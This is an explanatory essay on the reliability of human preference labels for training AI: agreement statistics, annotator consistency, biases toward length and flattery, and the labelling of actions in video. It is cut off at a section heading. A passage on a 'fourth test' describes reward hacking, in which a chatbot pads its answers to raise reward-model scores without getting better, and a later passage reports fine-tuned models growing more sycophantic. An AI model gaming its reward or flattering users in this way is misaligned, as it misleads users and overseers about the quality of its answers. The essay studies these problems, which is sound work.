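# Which human signals can be labelled reliably enough to teach AI systems what people prefer?

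## What is being labelled, and when is a label reliable?

Preference learning means training a system to predict what people prefer, and then act on it, using data about those people. Makers of chatbots and recommendation systems depend on it because much of what they want, such as a better poem, can't be checked by a program the way a sum can. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert treats preferences as the fallback for such tasks.

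The data can come from almost anything people do or report, such as a click, a glance, a thumbs-up, a mood diary, or a judgement a month later on whether some advice worked. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers and still thought it unclear how to collect such feedback efficiently and without bias. One small example can introduce most of the terms and arithmetic needed to compare these signals.

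### From a choice to a score

Somebody asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the system shows two answers side by side. Answer A is three sentences long, while answer B gives the same method over a full page, with headings and a list of products. The person clicks on A. The developer stores the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one together as the label.

The usual reason for asking people to compare answers rather than score them is that they find it far easier to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). But a comparison establishes rather little. As Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer need only be better than the alternative shown, so both might be bad.

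To turn choices into scores, most developers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r, and the gap between two scores fixes the probability of a choice:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 about 0.95. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from people's choices. If 80 people in 100 choose A, the gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same question.

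In practice the scores come from a neural network, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and outputs r. For each stored comparison, the training penalty is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With a gap of 1.39 in A's favour, a choice of A adds 0.22 to the total penalty and a choice of B adds 1.61. Training adjusts the network to minimise this total, which brings its predicted choice rates closer to the observed ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. The finished reward model then scores new answers from the chatbot, and the chatbot is trained further to give answers that score well.

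*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula: preferences run in a consistent order, a single number captures them, only the difference in scores matters, and it doesn't matter which annotator chose. (An annotator is someone who labels data for training or evaluation, as distinct from the user.) Real data often violate these assumptions. Suppose people compare a short answer, an accurate one and a friendly one, and 70% prefer short to accurate, 70% accurate to friendly, and 70% friendly to short. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. If each pair comes up equally often, the fitted model gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair instead of 70%. Pukdee and colleagues prove the general result that when the data do not fit the formula, training moves towards the closest approximation that does.

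The assumption about annotators causes a subtler problem. If 60% of people firmly want the short answer and 40% firmly want the long one, their pooled choices produce the same scores as those of a single person who wavers 60 to 40. A stored choice also doesn't include the reason for it. The person may have picked A because it was brief, or because B gave dangerous advice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) attributes a common fault in reward models to this missing information: with only the choice to learn from, the model relies on patterns across similar examples and tends to pick up surface features that happen to accompany winning answers.

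### Who or what makes the label

A signal is anything a person does, attends to, says, feels or judges that may carry information about what they prefer, and a label is the record of that signal. The same signal can be recorded by the person reporting on themselves, by an outside annotator judging it, or by software logging it. For example, whether the answer about the jumper pleased its reader could be recorded as the reader's own thumbs-up, a stranger's guess from the transcript, or a log entry showing that the reader closed the window after nine seconds.

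How a label is produced limits how it can be checked. When two outsiders judge the same transcript, their rate of agreement is informative. Nobody else can observe what a person reports about themselves, so the direct way to check whether a self-report is stable is to ask the same person again. Software produces almost identical labels each time, so running it again shows very little. A repeat run can confirm that a reader stayed for nine seconds, but not whether they left satisfied or disgusted.

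Paid comparisons, which are standard in chatbot training, fall between self-report and outside judgement. For example, an annotator who has never owned a wool jumper may have to choose between two answers on behalf of someone who has. Lambert lists as open questions whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values, and whether labels that people make at work carry over to end users.

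The signals themselves fall roughly into five kinds.

| Signal | What it covers | A label in the jumper case |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | What people do, such as clicks, purchases and return visits | Software logs that the reader copied answer A |
| Attention | What people look at, and for how long | An eye tracker records 40 seconds on answer B |
| Stated satisfaction | A user's own report that a response pleased them | The reader presses thumbs-up |
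| Feelings and wellbeing | Mood in the moment, and how well a life is going | The reader rates their mood, or an annotator sees irritation in their face |
| Outcome judgements | A verdict on what an answer led to, once the result is visible | The reader reports the next day whether the stain came out |

### Reliability and validity

A label is reliable to the extent that labelling the same thing again gives the same label, and valid to the extent that it measures what its users think it measures. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, tie validity to external criteria and note that studies of image quality often lack a reference standard, so they have to concentrate on reliability. The same is nearly always true of preference data, because there is no independent test of what a person really wanted.

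An unreliable label cannot be very valid, because random variation in the labels doesn't track what they are meant to measure. A reliable label can also be invalid, which is harder to spot. If two annotators always pick the longer of two answers, regardless of content, their labels measure only length. Yet they agree on every item, and would give the same labels again next month. Their chance-corrected agreement is also perfect, as long as the longer answer is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.

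### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It flatters them, since two people tossing coins over A and B would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts what chance would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement to expect if each annotator handed out labels at their usual rates without looking at the items. A value of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

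Two annotators might compare 100 pairs of answers and agree on 80. If each picks the left-hand answer half the time, the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. They might then label 100 single answers as acceptable or harmful, each marking 90 as acceptable, and again agree on 80. P_e is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is more than the observed agreement, so kappa is negative, at (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11.

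The formula's result reflects a real problem with the labels. With those totals, all 80 agreements must be on "acceptable". Each annotator marks ten answers as harmful, but they never mark the same one. The labels are therefore unusable for catching harmful answers.

Statisticians disagree about how to treat such cases. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, work through one with 90% agreement and a 95-to-5 split. Kappa is −0.05, while three rival measures range from 0.80 to 0.90. They treat this as a flaw in kappa and recommend one of the rivals, which seems right if the common label is the one that matters but wrong if the rare one is. The effect also appears in real data. In *A Phenomenal Person and Doctor*, a study of thank-you letters to medical staff, two people coding the text agreed on 90% to 100% of utterances in every category, yet kappa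 was only 0.67 because some categories hardly ever came up. There is also a gap in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), where AI judges comparing chatbot answers agreed 78% of the time, but Fleiss's kappa, a version for several raters, was 0.39.

Krippendorff's alpha is instead based on disagreement. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected from random labelling. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024) explain in *K-Alpha Calculator* that it works for any number of annotators, handles missing labels and can treat some disagreements as larger than others. The last feature suits preference data, where annotators often answer on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Two people who answer "A slightly better" and "about the same" have barely disagreed, but basic kappa treats them as if they had picked opposite ends of the scale. *Measuring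 inter-rater reliability for nominal data* reports that ignoring the order of such a scale considerably understates reliability. By convention, Krippendorff requires an alpha of at least 0.80 but allows tentative conclusions down to 0.67.

The usual tool for numerical ratings is the intraclass correlation, which *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) describes as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. The ratio is near 1 when answers really differ in quality and annotators add little scatter of their own. The two main versions measure consistency and absolute agreement. Suppose one annotator gives five answers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of ten, and a stricter colleague gives the same answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They never give an answer the same mark, yet the ordinary correlation between their marks is perfect, which is why Geijer and colleagues warn against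 using ordinary correlation to measure agreement. The consistency version of the intraclass correlation is also 1, but the absolute-agreement version is about 0.56. A difference between the two versions suggests that some raters mark systematically higher than others.

Test–retest reliability is how consistently a person gives the same answer on different occasions. For ratings, researchers compute a correlation between the two occasions, preferably an intraclass correlation; for choices, they can count how often people choose the same option again. The interval matters because people may remember their answers after an hour and may have changed their minds after a year. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, note that US drug regulators list the interval as a key consideration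 in their guidance on patient questionnaires. With preferences, a different answer on the second occasion could be a mistake or a new preference, whatever the interval. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their chatbot comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether the changed answers were mistakes or new preferences.

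Careful studies combine several checks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two chatbot responses were. The researchers compared annotators with one another, showed some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed, and included pairs of identical responses. On overall similarity, annotators gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 repeats and the top score to 46 of 48 identical pairs. Only the identical pairs have a known right answer, so they test validity a little, at least for the easiest cases.

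None of the cut-offs should be treated as strict. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for text, treats agreement as an indicator that depends on context, and Geijer and colleagues think kappa values from different studies can be compared only in broad terms. Low agreement also does not necessarily mean careless work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree when labelling preferences. Where people's tastes differ, accurate labels will reflect those differences.

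### Random error and systematic error

Errors in labels come in two sorts, and they do very different damage. Random error has no direction. Say that a true share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that a share e of all labels flips at random, through slips of the mouse or wandering attention. The observed share choosing A is then the true choices for A that survive plus the choices for B that flip:

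(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e.

If people prefer A with probability p = 0.8 and each label flips with probability e = 0.2, A wins 68% of the recorded labels. A is still ahead, but the preference looks weaker than it is, and the fitted score gap shrinks from 1.39 to about 0.75. Flipping multiplies the distance from an even split by (1 − 2e), so the order of the options stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels flip. Collecting more labels makes up for the noise, though in this case it takes nearly four times as many to be equally confident about which answer is ahead.

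This is why noisy individual choices can still produce stable estimates when combined. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising inside chatbot answers, repeatedly split people's choices into random halves and estimated preferences from each half separately. Split-half reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements carried a label and 0.966 when they did not.

Systematic error pushes labels in one direction. In the jumper example, suppose 60% of people would prefer the short answer if they read both carefully, but hurried annotators choose the longer one in 30% of the cases where careful reading would have led them to the shorter. The short answer's observed share is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which reverses the majority preference. Extra labels make matters worse. With a hundred, the margin of error still reaches past 50%, so a developer might keep an open mind, but with ten thousand the estimate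 is 42% give or take one point, and the developer is confident that most people prefer the longer answer.

Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases of preference data, along with a preference for certain formatting, undue weight on how an answer begins, and sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of truth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that a labeller may reward an answer that is confident but wrong.

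Agreement statistics are poor at detecting annotators' systematic biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Geijer and colleagues note that kappa and alpha do not separate random from systematic disagreement. Comparing the two versions of the intraclass correlation can separate them, but only when annotators are biased by different amounts. If all annotators favour length equally, the bias raises their agreement and appears in both halves of any random split. Detecting it requires evidence from outside the labels, such as an experiment to test whether people start to prefer an answer when it is padded with empty sentences.

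### Four tests for a signal

A supervision target is the labelled quantity that a model learns to predict or maximise. Before a signal is used as one, it should do reasonably well on criteria that include agreement, validity and cost. Agreement means that different annotators give similar labels, or that the same person does so over time. Validity usually has to be checked against evidence from outside the labels. Cost varies widely, since a product logs clicks as people use it, while Lambert puts serious collection of human comparisons at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

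The fourth test is what happens when a system trains to maximise the label, and a signal that did well on the other three can still fail it. Suppose that longer answers from a chatbot today really are somewhat better on average. A reward model that gives credit for length will then predict people's careful judgements quite well. But training the chatbot against that reward model tends to add padding, which is easier to produce than real improvement, so scores rise while the answers get no better. This is usually called reward hacking, and Pukdee and colleagues describe it as a continuing problem. A label that is valid for answers people have already judged may therefore not be valid for the answers that training goes on to produce.

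## How consistently do people judge which AI answer is better?

Side-by-side comparison is the standard way to collect preference labels for chatbots, so it is a sensible benchmark for other signals. People's choices in these comparisons are moderately consistent. Two people who see the same pair of answers usually pick the same one 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. People who see the same pair again a few days later agree with their own earlier choices about as often.

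### Agreement between annotators

*DMoERM* (2024) puts the usual consistency of hand-labelled preference data at 60–75%, citing early projects that trained language models on human comparisons, by Ziegler and colleagues (2019), Stiennon and colleagues (2020, on summaries) and Dubois and colleagues (2023). In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had two people judge afresh each of 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 helpful-and-harmless data. The two gave the same verdict (first answer, second answer or no preference) 59% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.40.

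In recent studies, how often people agree on the better answer varies with the task. In *TaP* (2025), agreement on 300 pairs of chatbot answers was nearly 80%. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed on only 56.0% of pairs, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.118. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters comparing 400 pairs of replies about dementia care reached an alpha of 0.59. Ordinary text labelling is no more consistent. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) revisited 14 studies in which people had labelled texts and found an average alpha of 0.61 in the more reliable seven and 0.28 in the rest. All of these alphas are below 0.67, the minimum Krippendorff recommends for even tentative conclusions.

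Some published figures look far better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons, but this covers only the labels left after cleaning. Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a six-point scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, with no midpoint. The researchers kept the three judgements closest to one another, and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. For the previous dataset in the series, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) also reports the figure before cleaning, which was 0.489. The same procedure raised it to 0.843, and dropping pairs with an average preference of zero raised it to 0.878.

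Cleaning of this kind would produce high agreement from almost any input. Number the six options −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. Among any five judgements, at least three fall on the same side of zero, and those three are never more than two points apart, so with five annotators the rule can't remove any pair. If all five chose uniformly at random, the three retained judgements would still have a weighted kappa close to 0.9. The 0.489 shows that the real annotators agreed much more than they would have by chance, and it is the fairer figure to compare with other studies.

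People also agree less when the two options are similar, which could become a bigger problem as models improve. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people per pair to compare clips of a simulated figure learning to stand, walk or run. They trained one version of the figure on the crowd's choices and another on labels that a program computed from the task's true score. The two versions did about equally well until the last round of feedback. After that round, the crowd-trained figure reached 61% of the reference performance at standing and the program-trained one reached 96%, with smaller gaps for walking and running. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to guide training once both clips are close to the goal. The evidence is somewhat mixed, because in the late rounds the crowd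 agreed with the program less often for walking but slightly more often for standing and running.

### Agreement with oneself

The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives some idea of how much of this disagreement could come from individuals judging inconsistently. Its ten participants, who couldn't see their choices from three days before, favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first called one answer "much better" (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (58.6%).

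A simple model reproduces the overall figure. Suppose that a person really prefers one answer in each pair, but picks the other by mistake one time in five, independently on each occasion. They give the same verdict twice if they are right both times or wrong both times:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

The same calculation implies an error rate of about 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. Two different people with identical tastes and a one-in-five error rate would also agree 68% of the time, in the middle of the early range. So this much disagreement between annotators doesn't necessarily mean their tastes differ.

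But a different model fits the retest equally well. In this model, the person has a perfectly firm preference in 36% of pairs and chooses at random in the other 64%, so they would make the same choice twice in 36% + 64%/2 = 68% of cases. Enough repeated labels would reveal the preferred answer in every pair under the first model, but in only about a third of pairs under the second, because the person has no preference in the rest.

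The study is too small to support much more than this. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, even before accounting for there being only ten participants. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", and did so in 148 of the 821 judgements in the main dataset. Switching to a tie the second time counted as a change of side, so reversals from one answer to the other may have been rarer than 32%. On the other hand, a language model had selected pairs with substantial differences, which ought to have made the choices easier than usual.

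People's general wishes may be steadier than their choices between particular answers. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who had written a short statement in 2023 of how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This test is easy to pass, though, because people tend to recognise themselves in their own words.

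### Are the labels preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels look more like random choices by annotators who have no preference than mistakes by annotators who do. They think developers should check whether annotators have preferences before deciding how to combine those preferences.

In a 1964 study of survey responses, Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially unrelated answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, without holding an opinion. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The person does hold it at the time, but might have formed a different one if the question had been worded differently or asked at another moment. A classic sign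 of a constructed preference is choosing A over B while giving B the higher score.

Ghafouri and colleagues add measurement artefacts, such as a score from somebody who misread the answer, and genuine preferences, which should stay the same after a delay or a change of wording. They would discard non-attitudes, redesign questions that produce constructed preferences, fix tasks that cause artefacts and train on what remains. Repeating questions won't reveal when one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, because both will pass every consistency test.

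They looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people wrote their own prompts and scored up to four answers side by side, using a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" that hid the underlying 1–100 number. Each person then continued with the top-scoring model, scoring two more answers at each turn. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

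To find comparable items, Ghafouri and colleagues used software that turns each prompt into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. They set the similarity threshold at 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms. They counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent when one person's scores for the two differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 19.9% of pairs were inconsistent (136 of 683), compared with 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673). The median participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

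The PRISM rate doesn't measure how consistently people score the same answer. Of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical answers. In the others, people had scored different answers differently, as the task asked. A robustness check at the same threshold gives a much higher rate, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, but it may have the same fault on a larger scale. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations, and four opening answers to one prompt make six pairs, so the opening turns alone could supply about 48,000 pairs of different answers to the same prompt.

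The more telling cases are the 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were all identical. Scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. In the best-known case, a user typed "Hello" and got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The same person scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. A typical constructed preference involved a noncommittal answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, which could be read as balanced or evasive. One person scored it 87 and then 54.

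These cases show that large swings happen, but not how often. The researchers classified only repeats with a gap of at least 15 points, and they accept that they therefore cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are. They also classified the cases themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, which was almost inevitable given that question.

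Context can also affect scores. PRISM participants scored answers alongside others, so a plain greeting might get 50 next to a warmer one and 100 next to a garbled one. A score of 10 is harder to explain by context. But if all the scores on a screen shift up or down together, the shift disappears once a developer converts them into comparisons between answers on that screen.

### The framing test and the flipped verdicts

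The PluriHarms analysis is based on seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equally harmful, but in 16.7% of cases the same person's scores for the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 24.2% for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person scored 100 and 0, and 5.0% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be more harmful, but 7.9% of responses scored the supposedly less harmful one more than 15 points higher.

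One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which should count as worse, and some of those decisions are debatable. For example, the expected order put a question about winning the trust of children under 12 above the same question about teenagers, but some parents would disagree. A follow-up survey found framing effects in about 13% of participants, but it had only 15.

The most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. "Inconsistent" has another meaning here. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or child harm, the researchers calculated

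inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random batch of that person's scores.

A ratio well below 1 means the person gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters from each of three pools: everyone, the half with lower ratios and the half with higher ratios. They took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50 and compared the results across pools.

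Using only the low-ratio half, the more consistent raters, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms (11.3%). Using only the high-ratio half, the less consistent raters, changed it on 11. The published 18.6% seems to come from adding these two counts. Some verdicts would also flip with any random half of the raters, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

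The ratio is a doubtful measure of inconsistency because it can rise when people use the scale properly. The prompts range from benign to plainly harmful, so a person can reasonably give a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90, but this widens the spread within the theme and raises the ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and concluded that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient. However, strict raters may have lower ratios because they bunch their scores near the top of the scale on serious themes.

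Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who passed attention checks and vary with content and wording. In response to concerns about the cost of testing for consistency, they suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items. They grant that human feedback may matter less as developers turn to tasks that software can check, but note that safety training and personalisation still depend on human judgement.

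The strongest objection is that better statistical models could correct for the problem, for instance by estimating a separate error rate for each annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that this would treat empty and context-dependent responses alike, when they need different treatment, and that errors leaning towards leniency don't behave like ordinary noise. The point about leniency relies on the doubtful ratio. In comparisons, pure non-attitudes waste money, but they bias a reward model only if something pushes the choices in one direction. If nobody has a preference between two greetings, their random choices will split evenly and the fitted scores will come out equal, which is correct.

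Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how widespread the problem is, or whether filtering would produce better reward models. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their main evidence comes from scores, many of them about harm, and doesn't necessarily apply to choices between two answers.

### Comparing versus scoring

If comparing answers is easier than scoring them, annotators should do it more consistently. We can check this with two datasets in which annotators both scored and compared the same answers.

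Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 computing students do both tasks at different times, with the items reshuffled in between. The students scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the scores to determine which answer each student rated higher. The other check uses the answers from *HelpSteer2* (2024), which reports the agreement on helpfulness scores before quality control.

| Agreement between annotators | Comparisons | Scores |
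|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on which answer is better (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 59% | 54% |
| Same verdict, or at least one annotator undecided | 81% | 86% |
| Weighted kappa for the verdict | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Weighted kappa for the full scale | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Weighted kappa before cleaning (Wang and colleagues; *HelpSteer2*) | 0.489 | 0.465 |

Neither comparing answers nor scoring them has a clear advantage, and the two formats often produce different labels. When Dsouza and Kovatchev checked each student's comparisons against the same student's scores, they matched only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed when comparing. The items that caused serious disagreement in one format mostly didn't in the other, which suggests that the difficulty comes partly from how the question is asked.

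PRISM-X reports a similar result from a single sitting. Participants talked with four models, scored each conversation out of 100 and also ranked them. The same model received the top score and the top rank in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. The scores were more sensitive to small differences. They distinguished a model tuned to the individual from one tuned on everyone's pooled preferences, with a gap of 1.46 points, while the rankings showed no significant difference between the two.

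In the HelpSteer2 data, comparisons were more sensitive than helpfulness scores. Wang and colleagues found that when two answers had the same helpfulness score, the combined comparisons still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases. But annotators had to pick a side unless neither answer was valid. People often declare a tie when they are allowed to. They did so in 18% of the judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 20% of those by Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, and 39 of 96 in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). A forced choice makes these ties look like preferences. Wang and colleagues forced the choice to make annotators look harder at small differences, then excluded from training the 22% of pairs on which the judgements cancelled out.

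Breaking the judgement into parts seems to improve agreement more than switching between formats. *DMoERM* reports an experiment with 200 pairs of creative texts. For half the pairs, one group of annotators just chose the better text. For the other half, annotators first scored five qualities, such as readability and logic, and then gave an overall verdict. These overall verdicts agreed more often. The gain in reliability may come from everybody using the researchers' list of what matters instead of their own.

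### What sways the choice

For training, systematic preferences matter more than random inconsistency. The best measured is a preference for longer answers. In PRISM-X, each additional 100 characters in a model's first answer multiplied the odds that people would choose it by 1.57. If two answers were otherwise equal, an extra 100 characters would raise the longer one's chance of being chosen from 50% to 61%. First answers averaged roughly 300 characters, so 100 more is an increase of about a third. The effect may not all be bias, since longer answers can contain more useful content.

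Kirk and colleagues also had a language model rate the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits, and estimated the effect of each while holding length and the other traits constant. An extra point for sycophancy was associated with a user score 2.25 points higher out of 100. The increase was 1.11 points for behaving like a friend (which the researchers call relationship-seeking) and 4.88 points for specific, tailored content, which suggests that people respond to substance as well as to flattery and friendliness. The trait ratings barely changed when the language model repeated them, which shows that they are reliable but not that they are accurate.

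The evidence on confident tone is weaker. Taking clear positions instead of hedging made no detectable difference to the scores people gave, and each extra point for clear positions raised the odds of being ranked first by only 7%. This measure doesn't isolate sounding sure of a false statement. *Rational Clarification* provides a rough check on accuracy: when people expressed a preference, they chose the answer that scored higher on an automatic correctness measure in 41 of 57 cases (72%). However, they had the source material in front of them, and errors that show up only later are harder to catch.

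Style and formatting are harder to judge consistently, partly because tastes differ between groups. Kirk and colleagues cite work by Movva and colleagues showing that Reddit users favour informal answers while PRISM participants dislike them. The company that manages the annotators may also affect their ratings. In HelpSteer3, annotators working through Scale AI mostly called one answer "better" or "much better", while those working through Translated, who judged the multilingual items, more often chose less decisive ratings. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two groups were trained differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so the answers differed less.

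An answer's position on the screen has a small effect on how often people choose it, which developers can easily remove. PRISM-X placed the four models' answers in random order, so each position should have won 25% of the time, but the rightmost won 28.6%. Shuffling the order spreads this advantage evenly across models. Developers can't remove the effects of length or flattery this way, because they are part of the answer.

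PRISM-X also examines models trained on labels with these leanings. During the original data collection, the researchers had told the models to stay under 50 words so that length wouldn't distort people's judgements. Even so, when Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned models on those judgements, their first answers were 71 characters longer than those of models without this training. The fine-tuned models also scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking. In blind tests people preferred them to the original model, although this advantage shrank considerably once the analysis adjusted for length.

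## Can annotators reliably label what people do?

Whether somebody picked up a cup seems less a matter of opinion than which of two answers is better. Outside annotators tend to agree on visible actions when they share a list of labels. They agree less when they describe actions in their own words, and usually even less when they have to say what an action was for. With chatbots, the action that matters most is the user's next message. Annotators can classify these messages fairly consistently, but it is less clear what a model should learn from them.

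### Naming an action and timing it

Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and Gupta (2017), in *What Actions are Needed for Understanding Human Actions in Videos?*, showed online workers videos of people at home and asked which of 157 activities each video contained. Workers hardly ever confused objects. If somebody was holding a cup, the chance that a worker would wrongly choose the same verb with a different object, such as "holding a broom", was 0.3%. The chance of confusing verbs, such as "holding a cup" with "drinking from a cup", was higher, at 1.3%.

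Agreement drops sharply when annotators write their own descriptions. In *IndEgo* (2025), a collection of industrial work filmed with wearable cameras, up to three people separately labelled the same three hours of video. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.97 for the main steps of each procedure, but 0.25 for the exact verb and noun in each frame. The second figure rose to 0.54 when the researchers treated synonyms such as "hex key" and "allen wrench" as the same word.

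Some of the remaining disagreement was over how finely to divide the action. One annotator wrote "pick up device" and then "rotate device", where another wrote "flip device" for the whole segment. In other cases one annotator described the movement and another its purpose, as with "search the drawer" and "find tool", or "hold metal bar" and "assist coworker". All of these labels are correct, so the low alpha does not mean anyone misread the video. But a model that predicts one description will still score lower when the stored label is the other.

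Trained coders with a fixed scheme do better. *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research* reports overall kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 between pairs of coders. But while kappa was at least 0.88 for interfering behaviours in every study, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 for social communication.

Annotators also have to decide when an action starts and stops. The usual measure of agreement is overlap, the time both annotators marked divided by the time either marked. If one marks seconds 10 to 14 and the other 11 to 15, they share three seconds out of five, or 60%. When Sigurdsson and colleagues asked workers to mark activities again, the overlap with the existing labels averaged 72.5% for home videos and 58.7% for sports. The median error was 0.9 seconds for starts and 1.4 seconds for ends. *Know-Show* (2025) also found ends harder to place, with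 average differences of 0.7 seconds for ends and 0.4 for starts.

These errors look large or small depending on the measure. A one-second shift reduces the overlap to 33% for a two-second action, but only to 90% for a twenty-second one. *When Did It Happen?* (Ignat et al., 2022) reports alphas of 0.78 to 0.90 for the timing of actions in video diaries. Alpha compares annotators' differences with the spread of times across the whole video, so an error of a second or two lowers it only slightly.

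Clearer instructions can help annotators agree on when an action starts and ends. In *Trespassing the Boundaries*, Moltisanti, Wray and colleagues (2017) found that existing datasets differed in whether they counted picking up the bottle and putting it down as part of "pouring". They collected five sets of labels for several actions, and the average overlap was 63%. A different group of annotators, whose instructions divided each action into defined phases, reached 83%. But the improvement was marginal in a test with a larger crowd of online workers and two actions.

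Other researchers select for agreement. *HD-EPIC* (2025), a set of kitchen videos, uses at least three annotators per action and adds more until they agree well enough. *A New Multi-Domain Benchmark for Micro-Action Recognition and Detection* (2026) calls the timing of action boundaries inherently subjective and selects the annotator who agrees most with the others. As with the cleaned comparisons in HelpSteer3, the published labels are more consistent than the annotators' original judgments. For preference learning, a timing error of one second usually matters much less than a mistake about what the person was trying to do.

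### From movement to purpose

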